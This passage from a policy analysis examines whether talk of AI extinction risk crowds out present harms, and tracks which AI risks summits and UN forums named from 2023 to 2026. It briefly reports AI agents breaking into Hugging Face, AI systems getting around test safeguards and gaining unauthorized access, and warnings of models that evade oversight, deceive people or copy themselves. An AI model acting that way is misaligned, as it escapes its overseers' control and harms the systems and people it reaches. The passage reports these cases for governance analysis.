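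Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some differences will look meaningful by chance. After they corrected for this, only three changes in the table were statistically significant: both increases for existential harm and February's increase for immediate harm. In February, people who read about extinction came to think AI more capable of causing immediate harm too, which is the opposite of distraction. This effect was weaker in June and no longer significant after the correction.

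One result in the table supports the critics' view. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, just short of the usual threshold for significance after correction (p = 0.051). The June experiment did not reproduce this result. The 95% interval for the June difference, calculated from its p-value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. However, participants rated one statement about each kind of outcome in May and all of the statements in June, so the June experiment was not an exact repeat.

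In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. The experiments therefore considerably weaken the claim about public concern. Hoes described the result cautiously to the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

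Reading five headlines once is also mild exposure compared with what the public has seen since. In a resignation post in September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Months of such news might affect people differently. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about extinction had not mobilised people for long, and that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction campaigns could have done little to displace concern about those issues.

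Survey experiments can show even less about governments, because a participant can rate every risk a 10, while the chair of a meeting has to divide limited time among agenda items. Hoes and Gilardi also did not study budgets, staffing or officials' choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, notes that their finding does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

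### News coverage

Existential risk took up too little of the news coverage in the years around ChatGPT's release to have pushed out present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects, published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks, such as job losses and election manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles and existential risks in 7.24%. The share of articles on existential risk was lowest in Africa and highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%.

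These percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the articles, and it put 14.6% of 1,060 test summaries into a plainly wrong category. They also had to leave out most articles behind paywalls. But errors of that size are unlikely to reverse a seven-to-one ratio.

The extinction debate may have little influence on which AI risks a country's press prioritizes. The same researchers' related study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), found socioeconomic and environmental risks in 44.6% of South African articles on AI's harms but only 25.1% of Israeli ones.

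*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) similarly found that three leading US newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures. However, none of these studies covers the surge of September 2026, and none measures what journalists would have written about if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Attention to AI as a whole may be displacing other subjects. *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (Simon, 2026) compared more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI stayed at around 10% of coverage from January 2025 to June 2026, while climate change received very little. This does not prove that AI displaced climate change, since editors might have neglected it anyway. But a foreign ministry could likewise staff a new AI team with people from climate or disarmament, without reducing its work on any AI risk.

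### Laws and policy documents

Politicians' attention is harder to measure, and critics often infer distraction from the behaviour of companies and governments. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put this reasoning into a form that can be checked. According to the argument they reconstruct, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
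2. Technology executives dominate policy discussions and advocate self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
4. Political leaders write laws about possible future AI.

The argument is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract from that harm.

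Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they have been in other industries. Tobacco and energy companies gained their influence while playing down risks, so an industry can evidently be influential without predicting disaster. Against the claim that companies steer the debate towards the future, Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google quickly suspended a feature of its Gemini model in 2024 because it was producing biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which were already harming the company's reputation.

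Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. Their best evidence on legislation comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

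They rely partly on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald of what happened after warnings of extinction from AI were widely reported that spring. Online searches for researchers and organisations concerned with present harms mostly held steady or grew, though searches about copyright may have been an exception. Funding for these researchers and organisations also mostly held steady or grew. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak by itself, and the review covers only the first months of a debate that has since grown much larger.

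Attention to catastrophic risk could still have slowed the growth in attention to present harms. Without it, Newsom might have signed more bills on present harms, and foundations might have given more money to address them. Swoboda and colleagues cannot rule this out, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Still, legislators keep passing laws on present harms, which counts against the claim that they have abandoned the issue.

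Swoboda and colleagues concede, perhaps most importantly for diplomats, that the 2023 summit in Britain emphasised existential risk. They think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritise global warming over habitat loss. That may be a sensible division of work between international and national bodies, but it leaves out countries whose own institutions cannot deal with present harms. The reassuring evidence from California does not show that these countries are unaffected when an international forum concentrates on catastrophe.

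Policy documents neglect some near-term risks as well as longer-term ones. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) sorted US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 by 24 types of AI risk. The documents mentioned security, robustness and governance more often than most socioeconomic, environmental and emerging risks. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined AI policy in Africa and found little on safety. What it did find was overwhelmingly about near-term concerns, and measures against longer-term risks were largely absent.

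Neither analysis shows why officials left these subjects out. A preoccupation with extinction cannot be the reason in the African case, since the documents hardly deal with long-term risks. Attention to present harms may have crowded them out, but a shortage of specialists or a stronger interest in economic development would have had the same result. Overall, the evidence weakens the claim that politicians and journalists have stopped paying attention to present harms, though their attention may have fallen by a smaller amount.

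### Meeting hours and small missions

The claim that attention to one horizon takes attention from another remains untested for diplomats. Nobody seems to have published a study of how they divide their hours or budgets among AI risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) warns that if regulators overestimate the risk of losing control, they may divert attention from more immediate and measurable harms. This is a reasonable inference about organisations with limited resources, but it is not a measurement.

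Simple arithmetic can at least show when an extra subject would take time from others. Suppose a forum holds nine three-hour meetings a year and divides the 27 hours equally among five items, so that each gets 5.4 hours. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

If the forum adds an item on frontier AI and keeps the total time fixed, six items share the 27 hours and each gets 4.5 hours. Each existing item loses 54 minutes, or one-sixth of its time. At five minutes a speech, about ten fewer delegations could speak on each of those items.

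The loss could be smaller if the subjects overlap. Suppose delegates spend a third of the new item's 4.5 hours on AI-assisted cyberattacks, which they would otherwise have raised under an existing item on threats. The older subjects then lose 3 hours in total instead of 4.5. A chair could also take the new item's time entirely from one existing item, perhaps help for poorer countries.

States could instead create a separate forum for frontier AI, also with nine three-hour meetings. The older forum would keep its 27 hours of official meeting time. But a small mission might have one expert, with 100 hours a year for both forums. If each hour in a meeting requires two more for preparation and reporting, the older forum alone would take 81 hours (27 × 3) and both together would take 162, more than the expert has.

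An expert who split the 100 hours equally could spend 50 on the older forum, enough to cover 16.7 hours of its meetings. The table compares the time available for each of the five older items.

| Arrangement | Time on the forum's timetable | Time the small mission can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 5.4 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Frontier AI added to the same forum | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
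| Separate forum for frontier AI | 5.4 hours | 3.3 hours |

The separate forum cuts the small mission's time for each older item by 38%, more than twice the cut from adding an item to the existing forum. A larger mission could avoid this by paying for a second expert. The small mission could skip the new forum, but other states would then negotiate on frontier AI without it.

How much time the new forum takes from the mission's other work depends heavily on how often it meets. Before the forum existed, the expert had 19 hours to spare, enough to prepare for and attend two three-hour meetings. A forum that met only twice would therefore take no time from other work.

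The calculation would be the same if the new forum dealt with deepfakes and the old one with loss of control. It supports a general worry about adding subjects and meetings faster than staff, but gives no reason to single out catastrophic risk. Researchers could test the claim properly by comparing attendance records and speaker lists from before and after a forum took up AI, to see whether small delegations spoke less often on other subjects.

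## Which risks AI summits and UN AI bodies have put on the agenda, 2023 to 2026

The texts that governments issue after their meetings show which AI risks states were willing to name together, but not how much time diplomats spent on each. These texts emphasised catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024, opportunity and access in 2025 and early 2026, and loss of control again from September 2026.

Governments issued four of the texts at the AI summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that September. The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security and a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, followed in November.

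### Sorting the risks by horizon

The table below sorts risks by the kind of harm, whatever date anyone expects:

- short-term risks are harms that already occur or that present systems can cause, including unequal access to AI;
- mid-term risks arise when a few companies or countries gain too much power through AI;
- long-term risks are catastrophic harm, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control.

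The table includes only risks that a text names. A promise to protect privacy counts as naming a risk to privacy, but a general aim such as "trustworthy AI" does not count, because almost any harm could fit under it. An AI agent that has already broken into a network is classed as a short-term risk, and the possibility that people will lose control of such agents as a long-term one. These customary labels are flawed, but the table uses them because Kurbalija and others criticised the summits in those terms.

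The Geneva and Bridgetown meetings produced no negotiated text. The Geneva row lists risks from the areas where the meeting's co-chairs saw agreement. The Bridgetown row draws on participants' proposals and on statements by UN Secretary-General Guterres, who co-hosted the meeting.

| Text or meeting | Short-term | Mid-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bias, loss of privacy, deceptive content, cybersecurity, disinformation | None | Catastrophic harm, problems of control, misuse of biotechnology |
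| Seoul, May 2024 | Loss of privacy, energy use, unequal access | None | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades oversight or replicates itself |
| Paris, February 2025 | Threats to reliable information, unequal access | Market concentration | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access, demands on energy and natural resources | None | None |
| Geneva, July 2026 | Unequal access, human rights violations, harm to children | None | None |
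| Call for Control, September 2026 | Break-ins by AI systems, unequal access | None | Development that outpaces people's ability to manage it |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Cyberattacks | None | Weapons of mass destruction, misalignment, loss of control |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | Cyberattacks, unequal access, AI that is less safe in many languages | Transfer of power to a few companies | Loss of human control over frontier AI |

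All eight rows include a short-term risk, and five include a long-term one. Only two include a mid-term risk, which fits Baum's suspicion that the medium term is a "dead zone".

### Was Kurbalija right about Bletchley?

The United Kingdom called the first AI summit a few months after warnings of extinction from AI made headlines around the world. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the summit's purpose was "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI". The UK had therefore decided before the summit began which time horizon of AI risk it would focus on.

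A week later, Kurbalija complained that the resulting declaration mentioned short-term risks "only in passing" and medium-term risks not at all. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has one paragraph of about 105 words on risks in daily life, including bias, privacy and deceptive content, followed by one of about 180 words on frontier AI, including its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

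These issues get a full paragraph, and the signatories called them "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them, so "in passing" is too strong. The longer paragraph also covers cybersecurity and disinformation, which Kurbalija classes as short-term risks.

The complaint is fairer when applied to the work the signatories promised to do. Their agenda had two points, a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies based on them, and both concerned frontier AI. For harms in daily life, such as biased hiring software, the signatories expressed concern and mostly welcomed what other forums were already doing, but they planned no work of their own.

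Kurbalija was right about mid-term risks. The declaration does not mention the risk of a few companies or countries dominating AI. The nearest passage, on bridging the digital divide and helping developing countries build capacity, is about access to AI rather than control over it.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the declaration in November 2023, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The original group included the United States and China. Both also endorsed the New Delhi text, but it names no mid-term or long-term risks.

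### Seoul's wider agenda and more precise warnings

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the second summit, in May 2024. Beforehand, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak published a joint article promoting "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to KEI, a Washington institute that studies Korea. On 21 May, leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration that made safety one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity (UK government, 2024).

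Yet the ministers who met the next day described loss of control more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised severe risks from models that could evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. They also named models that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons.

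The ministers wanted to identify thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The Seoul summit widened Bletchley's agenda mainly by adding AI's opportunities, which did little for people concerned with present harms. The ministers wrote of guarding against the "full spectrum" of AI risks, but their sections on innovation and inclusivity mostly describe benefits, such as better public services and more productive industry. Those sections mention energy use and the digital divide, but not job losses or deepfakes.

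Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union backed the statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had supported the Bletchley text but were not among them, while Mexico and New Zealand were new supporters.

### The turn to opportunity and access

France gave the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, a different purpose and changed the name from the first summit's "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit". Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the five themes of the Paris statement as work, public-interest AI, trust, culture and innovation, and global governance. They did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

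The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) commends the earlier summits' work on safety but names no catastrophic risk, which makes it the first summit text to leave out long-term risks. It is also the first to say that countries should avoid market concentration, the main mid-term risk Kurbalija identifies.

The change suited the host, France, which wanted businesses to take part. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) trace France's strategy of seating AI company leaders beside heads of government back to this summit. France used it again in June 2026, when it invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies.

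Fifty-eight countries, including China, had signed the Paris statement by 11 February 2025. The United States did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second.

India went further in the same direction. Before its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, it planned to promote "AI for All", an approach based on accessibility, affordability and global cooperation, according to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many people hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI and keep its benefits from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies.

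The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven pillars, including access to computing resources, skills, science and economic growth. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", whereas "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley text. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the 2026 declaration. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" recommends technical solutions and industry-led measures without specifying what they should protect people from.

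Outside the declaration, speakers at the New Delhi summit discussed prompt injection, and Bengio presented the evidence on autonomous agents. Delegates could hear about these risks, but their governments did not agree to act on them.

The declaration also addresses some kinds of harm. For a country that cannot afford computing power, the harm is exclusion, which the declaration covers more fully than Bletchley's did. But it omits a concern that had brought many participants to New Delhi, the dominance of a few companies.

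Leaving out contentious subjects may have helped India attract support. By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the text, and by 24 February, 91 had, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, China and Russia were among them.

### Geneva and the governments that put capacity first

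The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, and the Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

On its site, the United Nations promised governance that reflected the priorities of all nations, not just "the most technologically advanced". Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, which would be about two-thirds of the 163.

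Before the UN Global Dialogue, UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) presented the central question as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm. Opening the Dialogue, Guterres warned that AI was advancing at "runaway speed", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

The programme had four parts, on AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The organisers had prepared it through six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that in these submissions governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, researchers and civil society, ranked safety first.

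According to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET), the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. Loss of control was not on the list, even though the Panel had presented its report on the first day and a quarter of the programme dealt with safety.

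One reason may be that delegates did not see capacity and safety as competing priorities. According to a UN transcript, a speaker in the safety session argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". Countries with the most computing power influence which risks researchers measure, which languages they test and whom others trust to certify a system as safe. On this view, a country that asks for computers and training is also asking for a say in what counts as a risk.

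The Dialogue's timing also mattered. It was the largest meeting on AI governance so far, but it closed nine days before Hugging Face disclosed, on 16 July, the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which shifted the discussion of AI risks more than any other incident.

### How loss of control came back

By the time leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week in September, the warnings had multiplied. The Panel was about to publish its brief on the Hugging Face incident. Several chief executives of leading AI companies had publicly called for slower development. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had warned finance ministers about banks' dependence on the same few AI models. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, who had led Geneva's work on safety, wrote in *We co-led the UN's dialogue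 on safe and secure AI* (2026) that they received these warnings "with wariness, but not with surprise".

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that on 16 September Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. His list thus included both inequality, the main concern of governments in Geneva, and runaway AI, which was now in the news. Guterres also doubted that companies could solve the problem by pausing on their own, because their pauses would be "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied".

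Five days later, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It opens with recent events in which AI systems got around the safeguards on their tests, exploited weaknesses and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". The leaders then warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage it, and insist that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

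In May 2024, the ministers in Seoul described much of this behaviour as something models might one day do. Governments then left the subject out of two summit declarations and took it up again two years after the warning, once the behaviour had occurred. This is an example of the evidence dilemma in diplomacy, because too few governments sponsored the subject until there was an incident to cite.

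The leaders asked companies for independent testing before release, and asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. This proposal took up the thresholds planned in Seoul and added a possible international body to act on them.

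Twenty states and the European Commission had signed by 21 September. The list shows 22 signatures because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed, which may be why *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) counts 22 countries. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. The September signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, so concern about control extended beyond rich Western countries. But they did not include the United States or China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models.

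Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' statements but also asked governments for licences, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to systems that improve themselves. The signatories had asked for none of these, although mandatory testing could be a step towards licensing.

Interest in AI extended well beyond the Call. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told reporters in November that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the high-level week, up from three in 2017, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). An earlier count in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) found that 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with only five delegations four years before.

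By either count, about two-thirds of speakers or more mentioned AI. This is good evidence that AI rose on the agenda, but weaker evidence about short-term, mid-term or long-term risks in particular. A leader who asked for cheaper computing power counts the same as one who feared extinction, and the UN reported that speakers focused on equitable access as well as on control and accountability.

### The United States and global governance

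President Trump addressed the same gathering on 22 September and rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre noted. The next day, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The United States declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement three weeks after President Trump returned to office. Under President Biden, it had supported the Bletchley and Seoul texts, including their passages on catastrophic harm and on AI that evades oversight.

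The Trump administration has taken part in international meetings. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which created no obligations. In June 2026, it got 34 other countries to sign a joint statement on AI opportunity that favoured growth, and in July it sent a White House adviser to Geneva to speak about adoption and economic growth. The NYU Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

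The administration has also responded to the dangers of frontier models at home. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the federal government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The administration thus objects less to discussing AI's risks than to giving an outside body authority over American companies.

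China supports an international organisation that it would help to lead. At a conference in Shanghai in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials presented it as a way for countries to develop their own AI. Experts at a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and some thought the organisation was more for show than a source of clear commitments.

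The same experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. This need for cooperation is a serious obstacle to the institution Finland and Norway proposed, because inspectors can verify little about frontier AI if the countries where companies build it keep them out.

Supporters reply that companies also need customers. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to accept common safety principles to gain access to markets. The European Union can credibly threaten to deny access, but the threat is much less credible from a small country that badly needs the models and has few other suppliers.

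### Paris again, with a different subject

Macron hosted another AI meeting on 9 November 2026, which produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The declaration, which some people call the Paris Call, is easy to confuse with the Call for Control, a separate text, and with the Paris statement of 2025, with which it has little in common.

The signatories warn about misuse of frontier models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also list the growing autonomy of models, misalignment, "including loss of control", and abliteration, a technique for removing the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. The commitments are mostly about testing models, reporting incidents and being able to shut systems down.

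Long-term risks went from absent in the first Paris text to central in the second, 21 months later, while the future of work and market concentration dropped out. The country and the president were the same both times, which suggests that hosts alone do not decide what summits discuss. The second text refers to the Call and to the Security Council's September meeting on AI, so its signatories evidently saw themselves as continuing what the summer's events had started.

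But the signatories had changed as well as the subject. China and 57 other countries had signed the first statement by its closing day. Nine states signed the second on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had already signed the Call in September. A small group that already agrees can write a more specific text than a large one, so some of the difference between the statements may come from which states took part.

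Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two parties to the July break-in. Gill counted 17 states and 10 AI developers by 20 November. On 23 November, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States and China were not on the list the Dutch government published on 10 November.

### Bridgetown and the small states

Barbados and the UN held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown two weeks after the Paris meeting. More than 250 people took part, although organisers had expected about 150, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency.

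The hosts wanted to discuss frontier AI from the point of view of countries that buy it. Gill pointed out that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have only six. A failure in a model can reach both groups equally fast. Many governments also cannot test whether a foreign model works safely in their own languages. The Panel had published a brief on this problem the day before.

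allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) recounts how someone asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados whether a frontier AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Mottley was also asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both, and wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale".

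Loss of control looks different to a small state. In Paris, developers promised to be able to shut down their own models. Mottley wanted the customer to have that power, so that Barbados would not depend on a decision in California. But a national shutdown switch would not stop a model from running abroad, and using it could cut off services that a hospital or bank relies on.

Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people, a mid-term risk that most other texts had left out. He admitted that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for it.

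Bridgetown was the only meeting in the table to cover all three horizons. Its Call to Action asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*.

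Bridgetown could cover all three horizons more easily because the organisers had planned for pledges and calls to action rather than a negotiated text, so no government had to give up one risk to get another included. It therefore shows that one programme can cover all three, but not that states would agree on how to divide staff or money among them.

Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Gill said countries could use it to build their own safety systems, and stressed that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. This modest description may make the framework easier for Washington to tolerate, although "independent oversight" is close to what Kratsios warned against.

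The proposal will soon need a new sponsor, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. The obvious place to discuss it is the next Global Dialogue, which South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. It is the only session planned before Guterres's deadline, and Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has not yet provided for a later one.

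### What stayed off the agenda

Military AI is the largest omission. According to a note on the 2025 Paris statement, the statement covers only civil uses of AI, following the approach of the earlier summits. The Global Dialogue's mandate excludes the military field, and the Bridgetown organisers also kept it out of their discussions.

As UN Secretary-General, Guterres could raise military uses of AI from the podium, but delegates had no agenda item under which to respond. In Geneva he repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, and in Bridgetown he called the idea of machines choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable". He also warned that the ability to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies.

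Excluding military AI has practical advantages. China and the United States may be more willing to send experts to a meeting that will not discuss their armed forces, and a one-day meeting has little time for another subject. But the exclusion leaves a gap in any account of catastrophic risk, because if a government loses control of an AI system, that system may well be a military one.

The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration, both from autumn 2026, also leave out job losses, biased decisions and sexual deepfakes. Critics could see this as the crowding out they had predicted. That reading is less certain because governments dealt with these harms in other texts. The protection of children was one of the co-chairs' four areas of agreement in Geneva in July, and the G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on children's safety online in June. A small state that could follow only one of these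 processes would have missed what was discussed in the others.

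## Which AI risks cyber and arms-control forums have taken up

Diplomats can discuss military AI, or AI that one state uses against another, only in the security forums: the UN's cyber talks, the General Assembly's First Committee, the talks on autonomous weapons and the Security Council. Present dangers take up most of the discussion there. Delegates to the cyber talks worry about states and criminals using AI to attack networks, while those at the arms talks worry about weapons that armies already use. Loss of control over an AI system that no state directs has come up mainly in the Security Council, which can discuss any threat to peace.

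### How AI entered the cyber talks

The Global Mechanism succeeded the Open-Ended Working Group on ICTs, which was open to every UN member and ran from 2021 to 2025. Singapore's ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, chaired the group, which held 11 substantive sessions, according to IISD, an institute that reports on UN negotiations. The group began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but its final report, from its last session in July 2025, included AI among existing and potential threats.

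The report covers AI as both a tool for attackers and a target. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, an article on AI-assisted cyberattacks, states recognised that AI models had made malicious activity easier, for instance by generating malware and deepfakes. States also agreed that AI systems and their training data must be safe and secure. An attacker who corrupts the training data can change how a model behaves long before anyone uses it.

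Governments disagreed about how much more to include. The European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize emerging AI threats. The United States and Israel opposed detailed treatment because they considered it outside the mandate of both the working group and its successor, the Global Mechanism. Better evidence about the threat might therefore not have changed their position.

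In the month of the group's last session, Ukraine's computer emergency response team detected the sort of threat that delegates had in mind, a piece of malware called LameHug. It targeted the country's security and defence sector and, once inside a network, used a language model to turn written descriptions into commands. Investigators linked it to APT28, a Russian-backed hacking group. The UN's cyber framework was designed to deal with cases like this, which have a victim, a technique and a suspected state.

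An AI agent that attacks a network on its own initiative fits less well, because it is neither a tool an attacker has chosen to use nor a target. A delegation could still raise it as an AI safety question, but the agreed language on safe AI systems does not specify what a government should do about a system that escapes its developer's control.

### The Global Mechanism's first plenary

The Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, chaired by El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) summarised the nine meetings in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, which it prepared with AI tools and then checked.

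| Date | Meetings | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 1 and 2 | Agenda, accreditation and organisation of work; start of the discussion of threats |
| 21 July | 3 and 4 | Existing and potential threats; voluntary norms |
| 22 July | 5 and 6 | International law; dialogue with companies and civil society; start of confidence-building measures |
| 23 July | 7 and 8 | Confidence-building measures and the directory of contact points; capacity-building |
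| 24 July | 9 | Capacity-building; other matters; closing remarks |

This timetable gives a rough upper limit on the time spent on AI. A UN meeting usually lasts three hours, so nine meetings last about 27 hours. Delegates discussed threats during parts of at most three meetings, so for less than nine hours. UNIDIR lists six top concerns under that item: ransomware, critical infrastructure, AI and quantum computing, groups that act for states, commercial hacking tools, and disinformation. If speakers had divided the time equally, they would have spent less than an hour and a half on AI and quantum computing together. The actual time could be higher, because delegates can also mention AI when they discuss ransomware or international law.

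Group statements make this time go a little further. The EU gave one speech for all its member states (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2026), and Australia aligned itself with a Pacific Islands Forum statement before adding its own remarks. A small mission can support a group statement without preparing a speech, but the statement can include only what the group's members agree on.

France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that discussed AI. Speakers described it as a "force multiplier" that automates the search for software weaknesses, speeds up attacks, and produces convincing phishing messages and deepfakes in large numbers. It also lets attackers with few resources do what once required a skilled team. Speakers raised threats other than AI as well. The EU, Germany and Thailand were among those who called ransomware the most acute threat, and South Korea said that stolen cryptocurrency funds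 illicit activities.

In its *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT security*, the digital rights organisation Access Now also called the rapid growth in AI models' capabilities a major topic of discussion. It wanted states to recognise that AI tools themselves have glaring security weaknesses, which expose people's data and can make services unavailable.

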